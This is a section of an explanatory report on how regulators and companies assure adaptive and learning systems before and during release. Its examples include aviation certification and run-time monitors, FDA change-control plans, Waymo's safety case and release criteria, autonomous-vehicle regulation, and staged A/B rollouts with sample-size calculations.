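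### What existing standards lack

In the study of adaptive systems that they wrote for the FAA, Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether such a controller could meet DO-178, the civil aviation software standard. They chose a fairly restrained example, which applied its new settings only when the pilot, a monitoring system or a failure triggered it. They concluded that the older edition of the standard was inadequate. The newer one, DO-178C, could serve if engineers first specified the properties that the whole system must have, such as stability, and then relied more on mathematical proof and simulation than on tests. Several things they needed did not exist:

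- Nobody had a method for sorting the infinite number of learned settings into a few groups, so that one test could stand for each group.
- Nobody could measure how much of the range of settings a set of tests had covered. For ordinary software, engineers can measure which parts of the code their tests have run.
- The main guidance on aircraft safety assessment said little about how to build a safety case.
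- Tools could not fully show that the compiled program on the flight computer met its requirements and always finished its calculations in time.

They thought regulators could fit adaptive systems into the existing framework without major change. But they had worked through only some of the standard's objectives, and they recommended trying the method on an actual system.

Jacklin had reached a similar view by reviewing 25 topics in the older edition of DO-178. Six were harder to satisfy for adaptive software, including the requirements, test cases and verification plan. A company can write all these documents, but the standard gives no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and the company's certification engineers have to judge that, and they have no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to compare with.

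The mathematics is incomplete too. Nguyen explains that engineers can use the usual theory to show that an adaptive controller is stable, but not how close it is to becoming unstable. They can calculate this stability margin for conventional controllers and routinely build one in.

Jacklin in 2008 and Nguyen in 2018 both reported that the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight controller for civil use. That appears not to have changed, since in 2024 the FAA was still treating learning during operation as a research topic.

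### Freeze learning before release

The simplest restriction is to let the system learn during development and then freeze it. The FAA calls the result "learned" AI. Engineers can then test the same version that will go into service. ACAS X, the latest standard for aircraft collision avoidance, works this way, using risk models that developers produced beforehand with machine learning.

An older form of freezing is gain scheduling, in which the controller takes its gains from a table that engineers have already checked. According to Jacklin, a detailed enough table can handle virtually any conditions that engineers define in advance, but not those they did not define, such as the many ways a wing or engine could be damaged.

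The main drawback of freezing is that the system cannot adjust to a situation its developers left out, and its performance may decline as the world changes. The FAA expects developers to consider, before approval, the full range of conditions the product will meet during its life. Developers may record data in service and use it to train a better version, which then needs its own assurance.

For AI that keeps learning in use, the FAA sees two possibilities: building assurance into the learning process or into the environment where the system operates. Either might need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. For now, the agency wants companies to gain experience with AI in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, before using it for more critical functions.

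The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar approach. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI and builds on earlier EASA papers that covered only models trained beforehand and frozen at approval. It has no force until EASA adopts it, and EASA planned further proposals to apply it to particular fields of aviation.

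Freezing is the sensible default for most products. Little is lost when conditions change slowly and developers can issue updates. The case for learning in operation is strongest when the system must react within seconds to something nobody foresaw, such as damage in flight, but then nobody has time to check what it has learned.

### Confine the adaptive part behind a verified one

Run-time assurance accepts that the adaptive part may misbehave and limits the consequences. A simple, verified monitor hands control to a verified backup when the unverified part nears a limit. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to work on industrial and aerospace control around 2000, which one of its originators summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity". They describe the second edition of an industry standard that turns it into a procedure for aircraft. The standard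 gives each part of the design a name:

| Part | What it does | Must engineers verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft in normal conditions, for example a learning autopilot | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the verified parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Checks continuously whether the aircraft, or the complex function itself, is nearing a limit | Yes |
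| Switch | Transfers control when the monitor commands it | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with lower performance | Yes |

The verified parts, which are the monitor, switch and backup, need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, engineers must build all three to the strictest level. They still save effort because these parts are simpler than the autopilot.

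Engineers then list the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds. For each of these conditions, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation in those conditions.

#### Where to set the switch

The monitor has to act while the backup still has room to recover. Suppose a light aircraft with a learning autopilot must stay above 150 metres. It is descending at 20 metres per second, and the backup can slow the descent by 4 metres per second every second. Detecting the problem and switching to the backup takes half a second. At worst, the autopilot speeds up the descent at that same rate during the half second, and the altimeter reads 5 metres too high.

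- During the delay the aircraft loses 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 10.5 metres, and its descent quickens to 22 metres per second.
- The backup needs 22² ÷ (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to level off.
- The altimeter error adds 5 metres.

The total is 76 metres, so the monitor must switch at an indicated height of 226 metres. The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Height needed to recover | Switch at |
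|---|---|---|
| None | 76 m | 226 m |
| Descent at 10 metres per second | 28.5 m | 179 m |
| Delay of 2 seconds | 151 m | 301 m |
| Backup only half as strong | 136.5 m | 287 m |

A monitor that always switched at 301 metres would be safe in all four cases, but it would interrupt many harmless descents. A better one recalculates the threshold from the current rate of descent. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the autopilot. If the autopilot regained control at 227 metres, the system might switch back and forth, so engineers could first require the aircraft to climb well above the threshold and stay there for several seconds.

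#### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used this kind of design on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the escape path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

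In ground-collision avoidance, the part that nobody can verify is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness or become fixed on a target. The designers had the system wait until almost the last moment to take over, because pilots would switch off one that interfered with normal low flying. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It works partly because the problem is unusually clear. The ground stays where the map shows it, and climbing away is nearly always safe.

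Nagarajan and colleagues describe designs with other backups. In one, a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic backup, and the human pilot is the second backup. In a German study of a cargo drone, the system ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual fence, so that it comes down before reaching a populated area. Losing the drone counts as a safe outcome because nobody is underneath.

#### A bounded gain on NASA's Moon rocket

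Engineers can also confine the adaptive part of a system by limiting how much it can change the system's behaviour. NASA's Space Launch System, which launched the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, has a conventional controller and an adaptive part that multiplies the controller's gain by a number between 0.5 and 2. The multiplier rises when the rocket strays from a reference model, falls when the controller detects unwanted oscillation, and otherwise returns towards 1, where the conventional controller works alone. Engineers usually design a rocket's controller to stay stable if its gain halves or doubles, so the adaptive part should not be able to destabilise the rocket as long as the rocket behaves roughly as they modelled it.

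The X-15's gain also had upper and lower limits, but the upper limit suited thin air and was far too high in dense air. Limits make adaptation safe only if every setting they allow is safe in the current conditions. Nguyen notes that limits also make a controller follow commands less accurately, and that the aircraft may still become unstable if its behaviour changes greatly. Tight limits therefore give the most protection when the system needs to adapt least.

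### The limit of confinement

Someone has to specify both the unsafe region, in terms a monitor can measure, and a fallback that is safe from every point at which the monitor might switch to it. This can be difficult even in aviation.

The F-15 engineers knew that unusual control surface positions could overload the structure. They tried to install a model of the loads as an onboard monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Instead, they flew only manoeuvres with predicted loads of no more than 70% of the design limit, and monitored the loads from the ground. Aileron loads still reached 84% at times, and the engineers had to correct the model after flights. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough for onboard monitoring anyway.

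The fallback was also a problem. The damage was simulated, so disengaging the networks gave the pilots back a healthy F-15. Even so, the engineers ruled out larger simulated failures because suddenly returning to normal would have jolted the aircraft too much. After real damage, the conventional controller might be unable to fly the aircraft, leaving engineers without a verified backup when an adaptive controller would be most useful. Under the ASTM procedure, they would have to build such a backup or leave that kind of damage out of the approved conditions.

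Outside aviation, engineers often have only half of what confinement needs. Robotaxi companies can limit where and when their cars drive, and a car can usually brake to a stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. The operator of a social media feed has an easy fallback, such as showing posts in chronological order, but no reliable way to measure when the feed is harming a particular user. It is even less clear whether anyone can specify a safe region for a general-purpose AI model.

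### Approve a range of changes in advance

Confinement can make updates easier as well as safer. One aim of the ASTM standard, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with little further approval, because the verified parts still limit what it can do. Medical regulators can speed up updates without a monitor and backup by approving the method of change in advance.

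In the United States, makers of medical devices normally need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software that improves as its makers collect data. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

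1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner. It states whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change.
2. A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect and separate training and test data, retrain the model, and evaluate the result. It sets the criteria that a new version must pass, and explains how the maker will install it, inform users and monitor it.
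3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a new version fails the criteria, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software tells medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists how to move the probe to take pictures of a patient's heart. Its maker included a plan for future modifications in the application. The task suits this approach because specialists can judge whether the pictures are good enough for diagnosis, and the maker can test a new version the same way as the old one.

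Pre-approving changes is faster than ordinary freezing because the maker can correct a weakness without waiting for another review. Each version still stays fixed while doctors use it. The regulator also sees the criteria before the maker knows the results, which makes it harder for the maker to choose a favourable test afterwards.

The weakness is that the regulator approves a procedure without seeing the versions it will produce, so safety depends on the tests. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a maker tries ten such versions on independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same test data makes the tests less reliable, because developers gradually learn what passes. Small losses can also add up: if each version may be 1% less accurate than the one before, the tenth update could leave the device almost 10% less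 accurate than the original. A sound plan therefore needs fresh test data and a comparison with the version the regulator first approved.

Advance approval also covers only changes that the maker can describe beforehand, such as retraining a model to recognise the same heart structures on a new scanner. It cannot cover an autopilot's response to damage that nobody foresaw, because no one can describe or test that change before the flight in which it happens.

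## Decide whether a new version may be released

Once engineers have frozen and tested a new version of the software, someone has to decide whether it may carry passengers. Tests alone cannot settle this when the possible harms are rare, so the decision also depends on design analysis, simulation, the record of earlier versions and a good deal of judgement. A safety case explains how all of this supports the claim that the version is safe enough.

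### How a safety case works

A safety case has three basic parts: a claim about safety that could turn out to be false, evidence (test results, analyses and records), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat the claim, which specialists call "defeaters", and what engineers did about each one.

Suppose a company wants to release new robotaxi software in a city where pedestrians often step out from between parked cars. One small part of its safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

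| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On streets with a 25 mph limit, the new version hits no more of these pedestrians than an attentive human driver would. |
| Argument | An attentive driver is a demanding standard, because many real drivers are tired or distracted. If the car meets it in a fair sample of cases, it will probably meet it on the street. |
| Evidence | In 1,000 simulated cases based on recorded traffic, the new version hits the pedestrian 45 times. A model of an attentive driver does so 60 times. |
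| Doubt | The simulated sensors may detect pedestrians sooner than the real ones do. |
| Check | Engineers repeat 100 cases on a test track with a moving dummy. By day, the real sensors match the simulation. At dusk, they detect the dummy 0.3 seconds later. |

At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 0.3 seconds. When the engineers add this delay to the simulation, the new version hits 70 pedestrians, while the attentive driver hits 60. The claim therefore holds by day but not at dusk. The company can either improve the software or narrow the claim and keep its cars off these streets when the light is poor.

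If the doubt had not been raised, the company would have released the software for use at dusk on the strength of a favourable but misleading result. Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that safety cases encourage this mistake, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and look for evidence that it is. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) accept that this criticism may apply to Waymo's own safety case. To counter the bias, Waymo has added two columns to the tables that make up its case. One lists the limitations of each argument, and the other lists alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

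For each test that Waymo relies on, the safety case has to show separately that the pass mark is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the car meets it. The distinction is useful because a car can easily pass a badly chosen test. Favarò and colleagues also warn that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) reports that car makers commonly leave the safety case until the end of development. They then tend to build the argument around whatever evidence already exists. The paper recommends developing the argument together with the system, starting with a preliminary argument once the requirements are written. Engineers who find a gap in the argument can then add a test or change the design while there is still time.

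### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a US standard for judging the safety cases of self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and interaction with people. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore conform to it while accepting very different risks.

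The standard requires an independent assessor, whose main job is to check that the safety case is complete and traceable. Philip Koopman, who contributed much of the standard's content, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that this assessor may work for the company. The company does not have to show the safety case to the public or any other outsider.

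Conformity to UL 4600 is therefore much stronger evidence that a company has considered the right subjects than that it has reached the right answers. The standard's statement of scope, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it approves a release, in Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues' *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company follows this procedure before it updates safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. Reviewers assess each candidate against twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups:

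| Group | Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Whether engineers have found and reduced hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
| Design | Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit known weaknesses, and how much harm could follow |
| Design | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement, and how risky any failures are |
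| Driving | Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids collisions when another road user creates the danger |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stranded when it should not |
| Driving | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
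| Driving | High severity | How the car performs in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, assuming the worst plausible harm |
| Known problems | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" |
| Known problems | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend operations if necessary |

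#### Comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo compares its car's collision avoidance with that of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of an unimpaired human driver who is already watching the danger. This is a higher standard than average human driving.

Engineers put the car and the model through the same scenarios, each of which begins with a dangerous action by someone else. They compare whether a collision occurs and how likely it is to injure anyone. The car scores positively if it does better than the model, negatively if it does worse, and neutrally if they are equal. Engineers then add up the scores within each group of similar scenarios, and each group has its own pass mark.

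The car can get a good group score and still do worse than an attentive driver in a few scenarios. The test also reveals little about dangers the car creates itself, such as a badly judged lane change. Waymo relies on other criteria to find these problems.

#### Simulation, road data and process checks

Predicted collision risk covers more kinds of crash. Waymo starts with collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service, and simulates what could have happened under different circumstances. It then predicts a collision rate for each level of severity and compares each rate with a human benchmark. Reviewers consider how certain the difference is and whether the new version does worse than the previous one.

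The prediction combines data from the new version with data from older versions that Waymo considers still relevant. This brings back the problem of pooled miles, because old records may be weak evidence about new software. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that some types of data justify more confidence than others, and that how much Waymo relies on each may depend on how much the software has changed, but they do not give the weights.

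Several criteria cover the company's work rather than the car's driving. For system safety, for example, reviewers check that engineers have completed every planned analysis and tested the resulting requirements. Process checks like these are poor evidence of how often a car will crash, but they can reveal a hazard that nobody has analysed, which a good driving record cannot rule out.

Waymo separately reviews whether its staff can operate the new service and respond to incidents. It usually uses a new assessment method for information only until the method matures, then adds it to the formal criteria.

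### Who makes the decision

Three tiers of Waymo staff take part in a release decision:

1. Each criterion has an owner, an expert who runs the assessment and recommends a target for the release.
2. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the recommended targets, and the Safety Board approves or changes them before the evaluation.
3. Once the evaluation is complete, each owner writes a report on the new version and presents it to the decision-makers.
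4. The steering committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
5. The Safety Board decides whether to release the version and is accountable for the result.

Setting targets in advance makes it harder to lower a standard after a disappointing test. But Waymo does not require a version to pass the twelve criteria one by one. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom determines the release decision, although single events have blocked a whole release or restricted one already in service.

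According to the 2023 paper, by contrast, missing a target delays approval and triggers a review of the engineering work needed. The two papers do not make clear whether Waymo ever releases a version that still misses a target.

### Approve the version with limits on its use

The Safety Board also decides how Waymo may use the new version. It can set four kinds of limit:

- It can restrict the operating domain, for example by leaving out dense fog until there is better evidence of how the car handles it.
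- It can require a phased rollout across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start.
- It can cap the total number of miles that the fleet may drive.
- It can divide those miles between cities, giving fewer to places where the risk is higher or less certain.

The effect of a mileage cap follows from a simple product:

expected harm = exposure × rate × severity

Suppose Waymo predicted 2 injury crashes per million miles for a new version, and one person was seriously hurt for every 20 injury crashes. (These numbers are invented.) Over 5 million miles, the expected harm would be 5 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.5 serious injuries. The cap matters most if the prediction is wrong:

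| Mileage cap | Expected serious injuries if the prediction is right | Expected serious injuries if the true rate is four times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million miles | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 million miles | 5 | 20 |

With the lower cap, the company would also discover its mistake while the harm was still small. It would see about 40 injury crashes instead of the 10 it had expected, and could withdraw the version before allowing more miles.

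Dividing the miles between cities works the same way. Suppose the fleet may drive 10 million miles in two cities. The first has a known rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles, but the second could have a rate as high as 10 because of its weather. If the company splits the miles equally, the worst case is (5 × 2 + 5 × 10) × 0.05 = 3 serious injuries. If it allows 9 million miles in the first city and only 1 million in the second, the worst case falls to 1.4.

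These limits work even when nobody can predict the car's behaviour well, because a company that has badly misjudged its crash rate can still count miles correctly. But a mileage cap does not reduce the risk per mile, so a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the cars is no safer. If the cars are safer than human drivers, the cap also adds risk, because people will make some of the same journeys in more dangerous vehicles. 5 million miles are also far too few to measure a death rate.

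### What outsiders cannot check

Waymo's procedure has sensible parts, but outsiders cannot tell how strict it is because the published criteria contain no numerical targets. Waymo discloses that it compares predicted collisions with a human benchmark, but not how large an advantage it requires or how certain it must be of that advantage.

Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, and must first agree on which measures to use. That is a good reason not to present Waymo's targets as an industry standard, but a weaker reason to keep them private, since Waymo could publish them as its own and let others criticise them. Waymo has published how it sets targets for some of its methods, but readers cannot tell from this which targets a particular release had to meet.

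Waymo also combines the twelve results by judgement. It argues that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources in one calculation, and this seems right. A weakness in cybersecurity and a tendency to block traffic have no obvious common unit, so a formula would probably make the result look more precise than it is. But commercial pressure can influence judgement, especially as product managers take part alongside engineers and safety staff. Waymo could reduce this concern without a formula, for example by publishing which failures always block a release.

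The reviewers are mostly Waymo's own staff as well. Safety specialists who did not develop the assessment methods write the safety case. Experts inside the company, including the owners of the methods, then check that it describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The 2023 paper justifies this arrangement as accurate, efficient and a balance between good practice from outside the company and knowledge from inside it. Insiders understand the system better, and having specialists who don't own the methods write the case should help them find weaknesses. But they all depend on the same employer, which has a strong interest in releasing the software.

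Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is some evidence that the procedure has worked so far. But it cannot show that the Safety Board would stop a bad release, because outsiders do not know how many bad versions the board has reviewed.

### What regulators require

Regulators could supply the outside check that Waymo's procedure lacks. California goes much further than the US federal road safety agency, which has long encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety assessments but doesn't approve or comment on them.

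#### California

Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. For ordinary cars, the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives a minimum of 50,000 test miles for each testing stage.

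These minimums can reveal a car that drives badly, but they cannot show that it is safer than a human driver. If a car drove all 100,000 miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate would still be 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

The decision therefore has to depend mostly on the safety case. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* defines a safety case much as UL 4600 does and lists 14 elements that companies must cover, such as the operating domain, remote assistance, cybersecurity and incident response. Companies must describe their evidence but need not submit all of it, because it may be highly technical and extensive, as the DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV also declined to prescribe a single safety standard, because none covers everything.

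The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a company running a commercial service to certify that it is satisfied, based on its tests, that its vehicles are safe. The company must also certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their approved operating domain, a limit that Waymo also sets for itself.

The DMV evaluates the safety case itself and may consult outside experts. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV wide discretion. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, from the level of automation to the days of operation. To amend a permit for a commercial service, the maker of an ordinary car must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. When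 public safety requires it, the DMV can also restrict fleet size, speed, and where and in what weather the vehicles operate. Waymo's Safety Board can impose some of the same limits.

#### The United Nations and the UK

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) summarises the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. They must show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and that it drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor the cars after release and report on their performance.

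Like Waymo's procedure, the UN rules rely on several kinds of evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft used a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A safety case allows for different designs and uses, but the assessor needs enough expertise to challenge the manufacturer's argument.

The UK supported the UN rules and also has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles, which must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the Act does not specify a crash rate that would meet this standard.

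None of these rules sets a crash rate that a new version must beat. California and the UK do require approval from someone outside the company, and the UN rules require audits. How much protection these checks give depends on how well regulators can judge evidence that the company has selected and described.

### Tests by outsiders

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan propose that outsiders test the car's behaviour directly. They describe two tests that testers can run without knowing how the car's software works.

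#### A driving test with graded danger

The first resembles a human driving test. It has 14 scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in front of the car, chosen to represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban conditions under study. The researchers base the difficulty on how people drive in real traffic. For the cut-in scenario, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset and calculated how hard a car would have to brake in each test case to avoid a collision. They class a case as high risk if it requires harder braking than about 99% of human drivers used, and exclude it if it requires harder braking than any human achieved.

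The car attempts each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the whole test. This is stricter than Waymo's group scores, which let good results in some scenarios offset bad ones in others.

#### A crash rate from simulated traffic

The other test estimates how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Simulating normal driving would take too long, because dangerous events are rare. The researchers instead make these events more frequent and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. Each simulated crash counts as

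probability of the events in normal traffic ÷ probability of the events in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in normally happens once every 10,000 miles, and the test makes it happen every 10 miles. In 1,000 simulated miles, the car meets 100 cut-ins and crashes in 5 of them. Since the cut-ins are 1,000 times more frequent, each crash counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate is 0.005 crashes in 1,000 miles, or 5 per million miles. Ordinary simulation would need a million miles to produce the same five crashes.

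Liu and colleagues tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed six of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract, but eight according to its introduction. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

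These results show that the method can identify a poor driver and find faults that its developers had missed, but they show little about commercial robotaxis. The researchers tested a Tesla on a track, but only in two scenarios, and it passed both. A system that rarely crashes is harder to measure, because small errors in the simulated traffic could outweigh the real difference between two versions.

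#### What outside tests could add

In a follow-up study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rename the driving test the "Behavioral Competency Test" and criticise what companies have disclosed. They object that Waymo breaks the system into parts and evaluates each one, whereas an outside tester needs to judge the behaviour of the whole car. This objection is not entirely fair, since Waymo's collision tests also measure how the whole system drives. Their stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot inspect the details of company tests.

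An outside test would provide a number that the company had not calculated for itself. California's DMV can already request more information and consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, so it could probably ask for such a result under its current rules. Outside tests could not replace a safety case, because they would not show whether attackers could take control of the car, whether remote staff respond in time or whether mechanics maintain the sensors. Companies would also have to supply each new version for testing, and could learn to do well on scenarios they had seen before.

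## Release to a few users first and compare

Some faults appear only in real use, however carefully a company tests a new version. Engineers can limit the damage with a staged rollout, in which they give the version to a small share of users first and widen its use only if it meets set conditions. Waymo's Safety Board can require a staged rollout for new driving software, but the method is most common on online platforms, where a company can easily change the software for only some users.

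Platforms usually combine staging with A/B tests. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the change.

### How a platform ships a change

Suppose engineers have retrained the model that ranks posts in a feed. They might release it like this:

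1. They check the model offline, by running it on stored data and comparing its predictions with what users actually did.
2. They try it on a very small group, often their own staff, to catch crashes and other obvious faults. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.
3. They give it to a small random group, perhaps 1% of users, and keep another random group of the same size on the old version.
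4. They widen the release in steps and compare the groups again at each step.
5. Throughout the release, software monitors the most important measures and stops the release if one of them gets much worse. A rollback then returns users to the previous version.
6. Once everyone else has the new version, they keep a small random group on the old one for months. This long-term holdout lets them measure effects that take time to develop.

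Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* gives 1%, 5% and 10% of users as typical early steps. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) reports that Meta expands experiments on its advertising system region by region, with health checks along the way. An offline validator can block an experiment before any user is exposed, and engineers have a "big red button" for emergencies. Meta needs this much automation because thousands of engineers run thousands of these experiments at once.

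The offline check cannot replace the later steps, because the stored data show how people reacted to posts the old model chose. Engineers have to guess how people would react to posts that only the new model would show.

### Why staging needs a control group

Many companies stage their releases without running an A/B test. They release the new version to one group of users after another, called "rings", and watch whether crashes or complaints increase. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft, explains why this is a poor way to measure a release's effect. Usage changes with the day of the week, holidays and other releases, so engineers who compare one week with the next can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more. In an A/B test, these influences affect both random groups in the same week, so engineers can often detect differences of less than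 1% between them.

The people in the early rings are also unusual, because most of them volunteered. In 2017 Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android phones, which made documents easier to edit. Most of the early users who gave feedback said they liked it. But in the A/B test, engagement rose only among the roughly 30% of users who edited documents, and fell among those who only read them. The number of people who switched straight back to the other view rose by 13%, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

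Xia and colleagues recommend running an A/B test inside every ring, with a different pass mark for each:

| Ring | Users | Usual length | Main condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Up to 1 week | The feature works, and no fault worsens a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
| Other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | As above, and people do not use the product less |
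| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | The feature has its intended direct effect, and no important metric gets worse |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | The main measures of success improve, or the gains justify any losses |

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if the change improves the measure it targets. Crash rates and loading times are common examples.

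In Microsoft Office in 2018, 35% of the tests in the two staff rings showed a significant change in a guardrail metric, 79% of them within three days. About 30% of tests in the two larger rings also showed a significant change, usually of less than 10%. These figures suggest that the later rings catch effects the early ones miss. They are weaker evidence that ordinary staging would have missed those effects, because Xia and colleagues did not release the same changes both ways and the figures do not separate harmful changes from improvements.

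A control group is useful only if it has the old version. Microsoft once ran a test on its news site in which a configuration error removed the search box for both groups. Users in both groups were much less satisfied, so comparing the groups showed no difference. Engineers found the error only when they compared both groups with users outside the experiment.

### How many users a test needs

Xia and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of each group:

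n = 16σ² ÷ (Δμ)²

Here μ is the average value of the metric, σ is its standard deviation (how much it varies between users), and Δ is the smallest relative change engineers want to detect. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting such a change, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the new version makes no difference. To detect a change half as large, engineers need four times as many users.

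For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the average is p and the variance σ² is p(1 − p). Suppose half of all users return to a feed the next day, and engineers want to detect a relative change of 1%, to 50.5% or 49.5%. Each group needs 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.005² = 160,000 users.

Suppose the feed seriously harms one user in 100,000 during the test period, and engineers want to know whether a new version doubles that rate. The rule gives 16 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.00001² = 1.6 million users per group. But it assumes that the outcome varies equally in both groups, and the outcome varies more when the rate of harm doubles. Allowing for this raises the requirement to about 2.4 million users per group. If the new version does double the rate, engineers would expect about 24 cases among users of the old version and 48 among users of the new one.

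| Outcome | Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Half of users return the next day | 1% | 160,000 |
| One user in 100,000 suffers a serious harm | Doubling | 2.4 million |
| The same harm | Rise of 10% | About 170 million |
| The same harm | Rise of 1% | About 16 billion |

A platform with a billion users can put 10 million in each group by using 2% of them, which is enough to detect a doubling of the harm rate. A test of that size would rarely detect a 10% rise, although such a rise would harm another 1,000 people once all users had the new version. The calculation also assumes that the harm happens and somebody records it before the test ends. If one user in 100,000 suffers the harm in a year, a two-week test needs 26 times as many people to detect a doubling, or about 62 million per group.

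The test also harms people. In the 2.4 million example, the new version injures 24 extra people before engineers can expect to notice the increase. That may be tolerable if the injuries are mild, but the risk of serious injury is why nobody compares two autopilots this way.

### Rules for stopping and shipping

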